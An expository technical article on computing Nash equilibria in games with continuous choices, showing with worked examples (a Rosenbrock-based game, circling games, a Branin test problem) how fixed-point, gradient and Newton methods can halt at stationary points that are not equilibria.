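# Why fixed-point and finite-difference methods for computing Nash equilibria can stop at points that are not equilibria

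## Games with continuous choices, equilibria and stationary points

A Nash equilibrium of a game is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. When the choices are real numbers (a price, a power level, a thermostat setting), people usually look for an equilibrium numerically. A program starts from a guess, improves each player's choice a little at a time, and stops when the choices no longer change. Even if the program has converged, the result may not be an equilibrium, because a player may be able to reduce its cost, sometimes to zero, by making a larger change than any the program tried.

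Games of this kind appear in engineering models of transport, communication and power networks (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014, *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*). The difficulty of computing an equilibrium depends on the shape of the players' costs. Harwood and Papageorgiou (2025), in *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players*, describe numerical methods as relatively mature for players with convex (bowl-shaped) costs, but not for nonconvex players.

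### Players, costs and equilibria

Each player i chooses its own variables x_i from some range to minimise its cost f_i, which also depends on the other players' variables. A profile consists of one choice of variables for every player. Much of the literature has players maximise a payoff instead. The two conventions differ only in sign, so a concave payoff corresponds to a convex cost.

A two-player game from Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025), in *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*, who run seven algorithms on it, is small enough to work by hand and already contains the whole difficulty. Player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 chooses a number y, with no limits on either. Their costs are

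f(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)² for player 1,

g(x, y) = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² for player 2.

Player 1 wants x to equal 1 and, with a hundred times the weight, wants x² to equal y. The function f is Rosenbrock's function, a common test problem for optimisers, but player 1 controls only x. Player 2 wants y to equal 1 and cannot affect the other term in their cost, which depends only on x.

A best response is a choice that minimises one player's cost over its whole range while the other players stay where they are. Player 2's best response is y = 1, whatever x is. Player 1's depends on y. For y = 1 the cost factorises:

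f(x, 1) = (1 − x)² · [1 + 100(1 + x)²].

The expression in square brackets is always at least 1, so the cost is zero at x = 1 and positive everywhere else. So Player 1's only best response to y = 1 is x = 1.

At a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. The profile (1, 1) is the only equilibrium, because player 2's only best response is always y = 1, and player 1 has only one best response to that.

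Regret measures how far a profile is from a Nash equilibrium. A player's regret is its cost at the profile minus the lowest cost it could reach by changing only its own variables. Regret is never negative, and it is zero for every player exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, build their convergence condition around this difference. Ideally, a program would report regret at the end of a run, but computing it requires a global minimisation for each player, which local descent was meant to avoid.

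Ratliff and colleagues therefore use a weaker concept, the local Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice only has to do at least as well as the alternatives in some neighbourhood of it, however small. They do so partly because they regard checking the global inequality as generally intractable, while derivative tests for the local one need values at only a single profile. They also point out that real decision-makers can be myopic. If the players search only nearby, a local equilibrium may be a fair prediction of where they settle, but it does not show whether any player would gain from a larger deviation.

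### Stationary points

Local descent works from slopes, so what it can find is a profile where the slopes give no player a reason to move. Away from the limits of the players' ranges, a stationary point is a profile at which the derivative of each player's cost in its own variables is zero. Vater and colleagues stack these derivatives into one vector, the game gradient. In the example it is

F(x, y) = ( 2(x − 1) − 400x(y − x²), 2(y − 1) ),

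and the stationary points are the solutions of F = 0.

The stationarity condition for a game uses only the derivative of each player's cost in that player's own variables. Chao and Etesami stress this difference from ordinary minimisation, where the entire gradient has to vanish. At a stationary point of a game, a player's cost can still slope steeply in another player's variable. In the example, player 2 would often gain if x rose, but player 1 controls x.

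The condition changes at a bound, because a player may want to move in a direction that its range rules out. When a variable is at its lower limit, the cost must not fall as the variable rises, so the slope must be zero or positive. At the upper limit, the slope must be zero or negative. Suppose player 1 could choose x only between −1 and 0.5. At the profile (0.5, 1), the slope of f in x is −151, but the profile is still stationary because player 1 would cut its cost by raising x, and x is already at its upper limit. One inequality covers all these cases. For every choice t in player i's range, the derivative of f_i in x_i, multiplied by (t − x_i), must be at least zero. Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026), in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games*, prove that when each variable has its own lower and upper limit, this inequality is equivalent to checking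 the variables one by one.

Every Nash equilibrium is stationary, provided that the costs are differentiable and each player's range is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. To see why, fix the other players at their equilibrium choices and write h for player i's cost as a function of its own variables alone. Let t* be its equilibrium choice and t any other choice in its range. The points t* + s(t − t*), for s between 0 and 1, lie on the line from t* to t, so player i may choose any of them, and at an equilibrium none of them costs less than t*. Hence

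[h(t* + s(t − t*)) − h(t*)] / s ≥ 0 for every s between 0 and 1.

As s shrinks to zero, the left side tends to h′(t*) · (t − t*), which gives the stationarity condition. If t* is in the interior of the range, the player can also step in the opposite direction, so the derivative must be zero. The argument uses only small values of s, so every local equilibrium is also stationary.

Papers use different names for stationary points, which can mislead someone reading a solver's documentation. Kosohorská and colleagues call a stationary point a "first-order Nash equilibrium". Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games*, call it a "quasi-Nash equilibrium". Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, use "local Nash equilibrium" for a profile that is stable only to first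 order, a condition that can hold even where a player's cost is at its highest. A reported "local Nash equilibrium" may therefore be only a point where some slopes are zero.

### The three stationary points of the example

Setting the second entry of F to zero gives y = 1. Putting that into the first entry and dividing by 2 leaves a cubic:

200x³ − 199x − 1 = (x − 1)(200x² + 200x + 1) = 0.

Its roots are x = 1, x ≈ −0.995 and x ≈ −0.005, so the game has three stationary points, all with y = 1.

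Second derivatives can classify some stationary points. Ratliff and colleagues prove that an interior stationary point is a strict local equilibrium if each player's cost has a positive second derivative there in that player's own variable, or a positive definite matrix of second derivatives if the player has several variables. If some player's cost curves downwards in any direction of that player's own variables, the point is not even a local equilibrium. A second derivative of zero is inconclusive. In the example, player 2's second derivative is 2 everywhere, and player 1's is 2 − 400y + 1200x².

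| Profile | Second derivative of f in x | Player 1's cost | Player 1's regret | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≈ −0.995, y = 1 | about 790 | 3.99 | 3.99 | local equilibrium, not a Nash equilibrium |
| x ≈ −0.005, y = 1 | about −398 | 101 | 101 | stationary only |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 802 | 0 | 0 | Nash equilibrium |

Vater and colleagues compute the second derivatives and label both x ≈ −0.995 and x = 1 as local equilibria, but they do not compare the costs. The cost and regret columns are calculated directly from their formulas. Player 2 has no column because y = 1 is always its best response, so its regret is zero at all three profiles.

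At x ≈ −0.005, player 1's cost is at a local maximum. The slope is zero there, but any small step to either side lowers the cost.

The profile at x ≈ −0.995 is the harder case. Player 1 is at a local minimum with a cost of about 3.99, so any small change raises its cost. Moving to x = 1 would reduce the cost to zero, but the hill between the two points rises to about 101. Since f(x, 1) < 3.99 only when x is between about 0.895 and 1.095, player 1 gains only by raising x by between about 1.89 and 2.09. A program that tries changes of 0.01, 0.1 or even 1 will find no improvement.

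Programs commonly use the length of the game gradient as their stopping test, but it is zero at all three profiles, so it cannot distinguish them. Vater and colleagues make this point too, and treat the length only as a measure of stationarity.

Whether x ≈ −0.995 is an equilibrium also depends on the range of x allowed to player 1. In the earlier version, where x must lie between −1 and 0.5, player 1 cannot reach the lower-cost point at x = 1, and the lowest cost available against y = 1 is 3.99, at x ≈ −0.995. That profile is then a true Nash equilibrium, although the formulas and all the derivatives there are the same in both versions. The stationary point at the upper limit, x = 0.5, is a local equilibrium where player 1 has a cost of 56.5 and a regret of about 52.5. No test that uses only values near a profile could distinguish the two versions.

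This also happens in games that were not built to produce it. Kosohorská and colleagues report a case from an applied model in which an attacker chooses a number q between 0 and 1 and a defender decides how to classify the resulting data. Their solver, STON'R, is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point. In one instance with three data points, it stopped at a profile where the defender was playing optimally but the attacker chose q ≈ 0.7 and would have done better with q = 0. Calculated from their rounded solution and payoff formula, switching to q = 0 raises the attacker's payoff from roughly 0.01 to 0.08.

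### When a stationary point must be an equilibrium

With convex costs none of this can happen. A differentiable function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents. Suppose that, whatever the others do, each player's cost is convex in that player's own variables. Take a stationary point, and again write h for player i's cost with the others fixed and t* for its choice. For every t in the player's range,

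h(t) ≥ h(t*) + h′(t*) · (t − t*) ≥ h(t*).

The first inequality follows from convexity, and the second from stationarity, which makes the middle product zero or positive. So no choice gives the player a lower cost than t*. The same holds for each player, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Together with the earlier argument, this shows that a profile in a convex game is stationary if and only if it is an equilibrium. Arefizadeh and Nedić also state this equivalence and warn that it no longer holds without convexity.

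The proof fails at the first inequality. In the example, the tangent to f(x, 1) at x ≈ −0.995 is horizontal, at height 3.99. If f(x, 1) were convex in x, its graph would never go below that line, but it falls to zero at x = 1. The second inequality still holds, but it now gives a lower bound only for the tangent, not for the cost itself.

Non-convexity on a single interval can be enough to lose the guarantee. Player 2's cost is convex in y, and against y = 1, player 1's cost curves downwards only for x between about −0.58 and 0.58, yet that interval produces both bad stationary points. The cost is convex near the point where the program stopped, with a second derivative of about 790 at x ≈ −0.995, but this is not sufficient because the first inequality has to hold all the way from t* to the best alternative.

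When costs are given by short formulas, one can often check convexity by hand. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) shows that deciding whether a game has this property is computationally hard in general.

### Games with no equilibrium to find

Convexity also guarantees that a Nash equilibrium exists when each player's range is convex, closed and bounded, and each cost is continuous and convex in the player's own variables. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) credits this theorem to Debreu (1952) and Rosen (1965). The equilibrium need not be unique. Ratliff and colleagues describe two people in adjoining rooms, with costs u₁²/2 − u₁u₂ and u₂²/2 − u₁u₂. Each person's best response is to match the other, so every point on the line u₁ = u₂ is an equilibrium.

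Without convexity, a game may have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each player makes a single definite choice. Kosohorská and colleagues give a game of pursuit as an example. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1; player 1 wants the squared distance (x₁ − x₂)² to be large, and player 2 wants it to be small. If the numbers differ, player 2 gains by moving closer. If they coincide, player 1 gains by moving away, even by a small step. So the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, not even a local one.

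However, the game has many stationary points. Both derivatives are zero whenever the two numbers are equal, so every such profile is stationary, even though player 1 is making its worst possible choice.

The same result can occur with no limits on the players' ranges. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives an example in which one player chooses x to minimise sin(x + y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. At an equilibrium, this function would have to curve upwards in x and downwards in y. But it depends only on x + y, so its curvatures in x and y are always equal. At each stationary point they are both 1 or both −1, so either the maximising player is at a minimum or the minimising player is at a maximum.

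Stationary points, by contrast, always exist when the costs have continuous derivatives and the ranges are convex, closed and bounded. Kosohorská and colleagues prove this using a step that moves every player down the slope of its own cost, then returns anyone who has left their range to the nearest point inside it. This step is a continuous map from the set of profiles to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. The profiles it leaves unchanged are exactly the stationary points. A program that searches for stationary points therefore always has something to find, even in a game with no equilibrium, and its output will look the same whether or not an equilibrium exists. Cai and colleagues list checking whether a pure equilibrium exists as NP-hard, so an efficient general method for checking this beforehand is unlikely.

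A game with no equilibrium in single choices can have one if the players randomise. MIT cites a 1952 theorem by Glicksberg that guarantees an equilibrium in probability distributions when the costs are continuous and the players' ranges of choices are closed and bounded. But those distributions may have to spread over uncountably many choices, and a program that returns one number per variable cannot represent such a distribution.

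## How the fixed-point iteration works and what it guarantees when it stops

At a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. The fixed-point iteration searches for an equilibrium by repeatedly computing the players' responses until their choices stop changing. *A Bayesian optimization approach to find Nash equilibria* (Picheny, Binois and Habbal, 2018) uses this iteration as the benchmark for its own method and writes it out as follows.

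1. Pick a starting profile x, a relaxation factor α between 0 and 1, and a maximum number of rounds.
2. For each player i, hold the other players at their current choices and run an optimiser on player i's variables alone. Its result, z_i, is player i's response.
3. Move every player a fraction α of the way to its response: x_new = αz + (1 − α)x.
4. Stop if the move from x to x_new is small enough or the rounds have run out. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new profile.

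The optimiser in step 2 is the inner solver. All the players respond to the old profile, so the program can compute their responses in parallel.

*Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria*, by Berridge and Krawczyk, gives an example where the iteration works well. Two firms choose outputs x₁ and x₂, the price is 20 − x₁ − x₂, and each unit costs 4 to make. Each firm's cost function is minus its profit, and firm 1's best response is 8 − x₂/2. With α = 1/2, each firm moves halfway to its best response in each round. If both outputs start at 0, both best responses are 8, so both firms move to 4. The next best responses are 6, so the firms move to 5, and then to 5.25 in the third round. The equilibrium is 16/3, about 5.33, and each round covers three quarters of the remaining distance.

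### Conditions for convergence

Başar (1987), in *Relaxation Techniques and Asynchronous Algorithms for On-line Computation of Non-cooperative Equilibria*, studied the relaxed iteration mainly for two players with quadratic costs. His relaxation factors weight the old choice, so his 0.9 is an α of 0.1 here. When each player has one variable, the players' responses are straight lines, and whether the iteration converges for a given α depends only on c, the product of the two slopes. Full responses (α = 1) converge from every start exactly when c lies strictly between −1 and 1. In the market, both slopes are −1/2, so c = 1/4.

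*Distributed Algorithms for the Computation of Noncooperative Equilibria* (Li and Başar, 1987) extends this from quadratic costs to strongly convex ones, whose curvature in the player's own variables stays above some positive bound. It uses the combined response, which is player 1's response to player 2's response to player 1's current choice. If the derivative of the combined response never exceeds some q < 1 in size, applying the response to any two choices multiplies the distance between them by at most q. By the contraction mapping theorem, there is then exactly one equilibrium, and the iteration converges to it from every starting point.

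Outside the quadratic case this condition can be hard to check, which is why Uryas´ev and Rubinstein (1994), in *On relaxation algorithms in computation of noncooperative equilibria*, proposed another. It uses the Nikaido–Isoda function, which adds up what each player would save by switching alone from x_i to y_i:

Ψ(x, y) = Σ_i [ f_i(x) − f_i(y_i, x_−i) ],

where x_−i stands for the other players' choices. The largest value of Ψ over all y is the sum of the players' regrets at x. As Berridge and Krawczyk state the theorem, the iteration converges to a unique equilibrium if:

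- the set of profiles is convex, closed and bounded;
- the best response is unique and varies continuously with the profile;
- Ψ satisfies certain curvature conditions;
- α changes from round to round, staying positive and tending to zero, but slowly enough that the sum of all the α's is infinite.

For twice-differentiable costs, the main curvature condition holds if a matrix of second derivatives of Ψ is positive definite. This matrix is the game Jacobian plus its transpose. Its diagonal blocks are twice the players' second derivatives in their own variables, so the condition can hold at every profile only if each player's cost is convex in its own variables. In such a game, every stationary point is an equilibrium anyway.

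The other classical results are limited in much the same way. *An Adjustment Process-based Algorithm with Error Bounds for Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* (Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, 2018) tabulates six lines of work on best-response algorithms. Five assume strictly or strongly convex costs, and the sixth assumes that each player's own second derivative outweighs the cross terms. The iteration often works on nonconvex games, but there is no convergence theorem for them.

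Even in convex games, the method is not always run under the theorem's conditions. Berridge and Krawczyk mostly keep α at 0.5 because that converged quickly in their experiments, but they state that the theorem does not cover a constant α.

### What a fixed point proves

Suppose the iteration has stopped exactly, so that x_new = x. Then

x = αz + (1 − α)x, hence αx = αz, hence x = z.

At a fixed point x, every player's choice x_i already equals its response z_i. If each z_i is a global minimum of player i's cost against the others' current choices, then x is a Nash equilibrium. The argument does not assume convexity, and the relaxation factor α cancels out. Relaxation can therefore change whether a run reaches a fixed point and how fast, but it cannot create a fixed point that is not an equilibrium. Caruso and colleagues state a similar equivalence for two players with unique best responses,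 using a relaxed map that steps away from the response.

A real run usually approaches a limit without reaching it. Başar remarks that any limit of his relaxed schemes is an equilibrium. With exact responses and a constant α, this also holds for nonconvex costs, provided they are continuous. If the profiles tend to a limit x*, the moves α(z − x) tend to zero, so the responses z also tend to x*. In every round, player i's response has a cost no higher than that of any alternative t, given the others' current choices. By continuity, the same inequality holds in the limit, so no player can lower its cost by leaving x*.

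All of this depends on step 2 returning a global minimum. Picheny and colleagues' pseudo-code specifies one, and gives as its output a profile at which each player's choice minimises that player's cost over the whole range of choices. The usual inner solver is a descent routine that starts from the player's current choice and stops at the first local minimum it reaches. With that solver, x = z means only that the solver, started from x, does not change any player's choice.

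The two cases differ in the game built on Rosenbrock's function, where player 2's response is always y = 1. Both runs start at (−1, 1) with α = 1/2.

| Round | x with exact responses | x with a local inner solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.9975 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.9962 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.9956 |
| Limit | 1 | −0.9950 |
| Player 1's cost at the limit | 0 | 3.99 |

Both columns use the same starting point, relaxation and stopping rule. In every round, the exact response to y = 1 is x = 1, but the local solver finds a nearby local minimum and returns x = −0.995. Both runs converge, but only the left-hand one converges to an equilibrium.

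Running the local solver for longer or with a tighter tolerance does not help. Li and Başar show what kind of error is harmless. If the inner solver misses the true combined response by at most e_k in round k, then

distance to equilibrium after the round ≤ e_k + q · (distance before it).

When the errors tend to zero, so does the distance. With strongly convex costs, a descent routine can make its error arbitrarily small by taking more steps. In the Rosenbrock game, however, the local solver converges accurately to the wrong minimum, so its error is about 1.995 in every round.

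Picheny and colleagues ran the fixed-point algorithm five times on a standard pair of nonconvex test functions, using different starting points and approximating the derivatives with finite differences. Three runs reached the equilibrium, and two ended at a stationary point that is not an equilibrium.

The iteration can also move away from an equilibrium it has reached, though this is less common. It happens when a player has two equally good best responses at the equilibrium and the inner solver returns the one the player is not using.

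### Gradient play and equation solvers

Many programs skip the inner minimisation. In gradient play every player takes one small step down its own slope at the same time:

x_i,new = x_i − η · (derivative of f_i in x_i),

where η is the step size. Li and Başar describe an early algorithm of this type, due to Rosen, as taking a single inner step per round where theirs takes many. Away from the bounds, gradient play stands still exactly where the game gradient is zero. Its fixed points are therefore all the stationary points, including those where a player's cost is at a maximum, although the iteration is unstable around some of them.

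Methods that do less work per round can need many more rounds. Li and Başar compared several schemes on a model of two countries that fish the same stock, with convex costs and an equilibrium at (0.3, 0.9). Starting from (0.2, 0.2), exact responses matched the equilibrium to four digits after 26 rounds. Gradient play had reached only about (0.218, 0.218) after 65 rounds, and it diverged with some larger steps. The comparison somewhat favors exact responses because it does not count the work inside each round.

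Another approach drops the costs altogether and solves the equations F = 0, where F is the game gradient. Newton's method replaces F by its linear approximation at the current profile, solves for the step d in

(game Jacobian) · d = −F,

and moves by d. A fixed-point form of the same idea solves each player's derivative equation for that player's own variables, with the others held fixed, and repeats. Neither version ever checks whether a step lowers anybody's cost, so neither can tell a minimum from a maximum.

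At the profile (0, 1) in the Rosenbrock game, player 1's slope is −2, so its cost falls as x rises. Small descent steps carry x up to 1, its equilibrium value. Newton's method instead moves x by 2/(−398), or about −0.005, because the second derivative at (0, 1) is −398. This step puts x almost exactly on the local maximum of player 1's cost. The method raises the cost because it solves for zero slope, and the nearest solution is this maximum.

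*A Jacobi-type Newton method for Nash equilibrium problems with descent guarantees* (Bueno, Haeser and Kolossoski, 2023) gives two examples, both started from (−5, 1). In the first, player 2's cost is −(3/2)x₂² − x₁x₂ − x₂, which has no minimum in x₂ whatever player 1 does, so the game has no equilibrium. Newton's method returned (3.2, −1.4) after one iteration, with a game gradient of practically zero, and the fixed-point form reached the same profile in eight. At that profile, x₂ maximises player 2's cost given x₁. In the second game, (0, 0) is an equilibrium, but Newton's method converged to (−1, −1), where each player's cost is at a local maximum.

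The paper's algorithm replaces each player's second derivatives with a positive definite matrix and accepts a step only if it lowers each player's cost against the other's predicted move. It found (0, 0) in the second game. In the first game, its iterates diverged to infinity, which is reasonable because that game has no equilibrium.

### Runs that never settle

The iteration can also fail by not converging at all, even with exact responses and convex costs. Vater and colleagues use the costs

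f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy for player 1, and g(x, y) = y²/2 − xy for player 2.

Player 1's best response is x = −y and player 2's is y = x, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both players start at (1, 1) and move fully to their best responses at each step, the profile goes to (−1, 1), then (−1, −1), then (1, −1), and back to (1, 1). Gradient play with a step of 1 follows the same cycle, because both second derivatives equal 1, so each step lands exactly on the best response.

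In this game a full response turns the profile by 90 degrees around the equilibrium without bringing it any closer. Moving only part of the way cuts the corner. Each round multiplies the distance to (0, 0) by

√((1 − α)² + α²),

which is less than 1 for every α strictly between 0 and 1, and smallest at α = 1/2, where it is about 0.71. From (1, 1) the relaxed run visits (0, 1), (−0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 0) and (−0.25, −0.25), spiralling inwards.

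In Başar's terms, the slopes are −1 and 1, so c = −1, which is on the boundary of his condition. He also analyses players who take turns, each responding to the other's latest choice. If player 1 responds fully and player 2 moves halfway to their best response, his formula predicts that they reach the equilibrium in two rounds. The run from (1, 1) matches this, going to (−1, 0) and then to (0, 0). Newton's method needs only one step here because the game gradient is linear, so methods that do not distinguish a minimum from a maximum may be the fastest where that distinction does not matter.

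A smaller α does not help when c is greater than 1. Another game from Vater and colleagues has costs x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy. The equilibrium is again (0, 0), and the responses are −3y/2 and −3x/2, so c = 2.25. At (1, −1) the responses are (1.5, −1.5), which are farther out in the same direction, so any positive α moves the profile away from the equilibrium. Başar's remedy is to move away from the response. When the players take turns, player 1 should move away from its combined response by 0.8 of the distance to it. From x = 1 the combined response is 2.25, a distance of 1.25, so player 1 moves to 1 − 0.8 · 1.25 = 0, its equilibrium value.

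The figure of 0.8 comes from the exact value of c, which depends on both players' cost functions. Başar shows that the iteration also converges with an estimate of c, if the estimate is chosen using known bounds on c and whether c is above or below 1. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2020), in *Best response algorithms in ratio-bounded games*, extend the remedy to nonlinear responses. They use bounds that, when each player has one variable, amount to bounds on the slope of the combined response. Suitable steps away from the response converge when the slope is always above 1, and full or partial steps towards it converge when the slope stays below some number less than 1. The paper also shows by counterexample that no comparable guarantee is possible when the bounds lie on both sides of 1.

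A run that circles or diverges at least looks like a failure, because the moves never become small and the program reaches its limit on rounds.

### Stops caused by the stopping rule

The usual rule stops the program when the move is shorter than a tolerance ε. The length of the move is α times the distance from the profile to the responses, so the program stops once that distance falls below ε/α. If ε = 0.001 and α = 0.0004, it stops at any profile whose responses are less than 2.5 away. In the circling game, the response to (1, 1) is 2 away, so the program would stop in its first round and report (1, 1). Player 1's regret and slope there are both 2, so (1, 1) is neither an equilibrium nor a stationary point, even though the inner solver computed the responses exactly.

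Small gradient steps have the same effect. In Li and Başar's fishing model, gradient play moved each country's catch by less than 0.0005 a round on average over the first few rounds. With a stopping tolerance of 0.001, that run would have ended almost immediately, about 0.7 from the equilibrium.

Letting α shrink, as Uryas´ev and Rubinstein's theorem requires, makes this worse, because on a bounded range the move must eventually pass the test whatever the players' responses are. In the pursuit game, player 1 flees player 2 between 0 and 1, and no pure equilibrium exists. Player 1's exact response is 0 when x₂ is above 1/2 and 1 when x₂ is below it, while player 2 copies x₁. With a constant α the run cannot converge, since any limit would have to be an equilibrium. With α = 1/k in round k, the shrinking steps average out player 1's jumps, and both numbers approach 1/2. A tolerance of 0.001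 stops the run by round 1,415.

At (1/2, 1/2) player 1 gets its worst possible payoff. The game has an equilibrium in which player 1 picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and player 2 picks 1/2. The program has in effect reported the average of player 1's random choice as if it were a single choice. The theorem does not apply to this game because player 1's response jumps, but a program will not detect the jump unless it includes a check for one.

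Bueno and colleagues prove a related result for their own algorithm. If its profiles converge and the step sizes stay above some positive number, the limit is stationary for both players. If the step sizes may shrink to zero, they can guarantee stationarity for only one player.

Dividing the move by α, or by η in gradient play, fixes this. The program then tests the distance to the responses, or the length of the game gradient, so a small step alone can no longer stop the iteration. Berridge and Krawczyk stop only when the largest value of Ψ, the players' total regret, falls below a tolerance. This tests for an equilibrium if the maximisation is exact. But in the Rosenbrock game, a local solver that starts from the current profile finds no improvement at x ≈ −0.995, so the computed regret is zero and the profile passes the test.

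## How the starting point decides where the iteration ends

In the Rosenbrock game, a local inner solver that starts from (−1, 1) returns x ≈ −0.995, while the same solver started from (0.5, 1) returns the equilibrium value, x = 1. A point's basin of attraction is the set of starting profiles from which an iteration ends at that point. On the line y = 1, the border between the two basins is the local maximum of player 1's cost at x ≈ −0.005, and each run ends on the side where it began. The equilibrium's basin need not be the largest, and a user who does not know the equilibrium cannot tell which basin the starting profile is in.

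### Five runs on a test problem

Two of the five fixed-point runs by Picheny and colleagues ended in the wrong place. For these runs they took a problem with two variables and two cost functions from a 2012 thesis by J. M. Parr and gave each variable to a different player. Player 1 chooses x₁ between −5 and 10, and player 2 chooses x₂ between 0 and 15. Their costs are

f₁ = (x₂ − 5.1(x₁/2π)² + 5x₁/π − 6)² + 10[(1 − 1/(8π)) cos x₁ + 1] for player 1,

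f₂ = −√[(10.5 − x₁)(x₁ + 5.5)(x₂ + 0.5)] − (x₂ − 5.1(x₁/2π)² − 6)²/30 − [(1 − 1/(8π)) cos x₁ + 1]/3 for player 2.

Player 1's cost is the Branin function, a common test case for optimisers, over the usual ranges given in Simon Fraser University's *Branin Function*. Neither player's cost is convex. The equilibrium is (−3.786, 15), where player 2 is at its upper limit.

Each run used between 200 and 1,000 evaluations. The two that failed ended at a point that the paper gives as (1, 1).

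The paper divides the same ranges into a 31 × 31 grid, which has 961 profiles, and calls the fixed-point algorithm only marginally better than trying them all. That may overrate the algorithm, since a run can use 1,000 evaluations and return the wrong point with no warning. A full grid gives both players' costs at every grid profile, so a program can compute each player's regret within the grid without further evaluations. The paper's own Bayesian method needed 8 to 14 evaluations and found the equilibrium in all five of its runs.

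### The point reported as (1, 1)

The point (1, 1) is not stationary in the coordinates of the printed formulas. It lies well inside both players' ranges, so both slopes would have to be zero there, but the formulas give a slope of about −17.5 for f₁ in x₁ and about −2.9 for f₂ in x₂.

Judging by the software, the paper apparently reports the equilibrium in the original units and the false stopping point in units rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In *Package GPGame*, the documentation of the program that accompanies the paper, Picheny and Binois code the same two functions with both variables rescaled this way. The conversion is x₁ = 15u₁ − 5 and x₂ = 15u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the rescaled variables. The documentation page *TestFunctions*, from a related package, also gives the unit square as the domain of Parr's problem. In these units, (1, 1) is the corner x₁ = 10, x₂ = 15, where both players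 are at their upper limits.

The corner (10, 15) meets the conditions for a stationary point. The slope of f₁ in x₁ there is about −18.6, and the slope of f₂ in x₂ is about −0.09. Both slopes are negative, so each player would lower its cost by increasing its variable, but both variables are already at their upper limits. A small decrease by either player would raise that player's cost, so the corner is a local equilibrium.

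The corner is far from a Nash equilibrium. Player 1's loss there is about 145.9 and would fall to about 3.6 if it moved to x₁ = −3.786 while player 2 stayed at 15. Player 2 could reduce its own loss by about 2.6 by moving to x₂ ≈ 0.83. Any run that stops at the corner leaves player 1 with a regret of about 142, although both players' derivatives satisfy the stationarity condition exactly.

### Where the two basins meet

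With x₂ fixed at 15, player 1's cost rises from 3.6 at the equilibrium (x₁ = −3.786) to a peak of about 213 near x₁ = 6.23, then falls to 145.9 at the corner (x₁ = 10). Local descent therefore ends at the corner if it starts above 6.23 and at the equilibrium if it starts below. From the corner, player 1 would have to lower x₁ by about 7.8, more than half its range, before its cost dropped below 145.9.

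Two runs of the fixed-point iteration show what happens when player 2 also moves. In both, each player moves fully to the response that a strictly local solver finds from that player's current choice. The values are calculated from the formulas; the paper does not list its five starting points.

| Round | Run from (9, 5) | Player 1's cost | Run from (−2, 5) | Player 1's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
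| 0 | (9, 5) | 9.4 | (−2, 5) | 28.1 |
| 1 | (9.86, 15) | 148.5 | (2.69, 15) | 153.8 |
| 2 | (10, 15) | 145.9 | (−3.79, 15) | 3.6 |
| 3 | no change | 145.9 | no change | 3.6 |

In the first round, player 2 moves to its upper limit in both runs, because its cost falls all the way from x₂ = 5 to x₂ = 15. Player 1 responds to the old value, x₂ = 5, for which its cost has local minima at 2.69 and 9.86. In the run that starts at −2, player 1 descends to 2.69, away from its equilibrium value but still on the equilibrium's side of the peak, so in the second round it descends to −3.79. In the run that starts at 9, player 1 reaches 9.86, on the far side of the peak, and then moves up to its limit.

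The players' costs don't reliably show which run is going well. Player 1's cost is lower in the bad run than in the good one, both at the start and after the first round. Relaxation with α = 1/2 slows both runs but does not change where either one ends.

The peak barely moves with x₂, from near x₁ = 6.29 when x₂ = 0 to near 6.23 when x₂ = 15, so a strictly local solver never moves player 1 across it. For every x₁ below 6.23, player 2's cost falls as x₂ rises over its whole range, so player 2 moves to x₂ = 15 and player 1 then descends to x₁ = −3.786. This region covers about 75% of the square of possible starts. With full responses, all starts with x₁ between 6.29 and 9.46, about 21% of the square, lead to the corner. In the narrow strip above 9.46, the outcome also depends on x₂.

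If the five starting points were drawn uniformly at random from the square, a 75% chance of success in each run would produce three or fewer successes about 37% of the time. The reported result is consistent with this calculation, but the match is only approximate because a practical inner solver may take a long first step and jump over the peak.

### A third stopping point

The game also has a local equilibrium that none of the five runs reached. Solving the stationarity conditions over the whole square gives five stationary points. At two of them, (6.23, 15) and (10, 13.3), one player's cost is at a local maximum in that player's own variable, so a descent method moves away from the point after any small disturbance of that variable. The other three are local equilibria.

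| Profile | Player 1's cost | Player 1's regret | Player 2's cost | Player 2's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3.786, 15), the equilibrium | 3.6 | 0 | −21.3 | 0 |
| (10, 15), the corner | 145.9 | 142.3 | −11.5 | 2.6 |
| (9.56, 3.31) | 1.0 | 0 | −14.4 | 0.75 |

At (9.56, 3.31), player 1 is playing its best response. Player 2 would gain by deviating, but only by raising x₂ from 3.31 to 15 or close to it. Checking only player 1's strategy would therefore wrongly identify this profile as an equilibrium.

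Gradient play with small steps from (9, 5) ends at (9.56, 3.31), whereas the fixed-point iteration from the same start goes to the corner. The difference comes from how fast the players move relative to each other. At (9, 5), player 1's slope is about −8.2 and player 2's is about −0.23, so gradient play takes x₁ most of the way to 9.86 while x₂ hardly changes. Once x₁ is above about 9.5, player 2's cost near x₂ = 5 rises with x₂, so x₂ starts to decrease. In the fixed-point iteration, player 2 moves all the way to 15 in the first round, before player 1's move can affect its response.

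A basin of attraction therefore depends on the method as well as the game. If one program reaches the equilibrium from a certain starting point, that is little evidence that another program will, even if both use only local descent.

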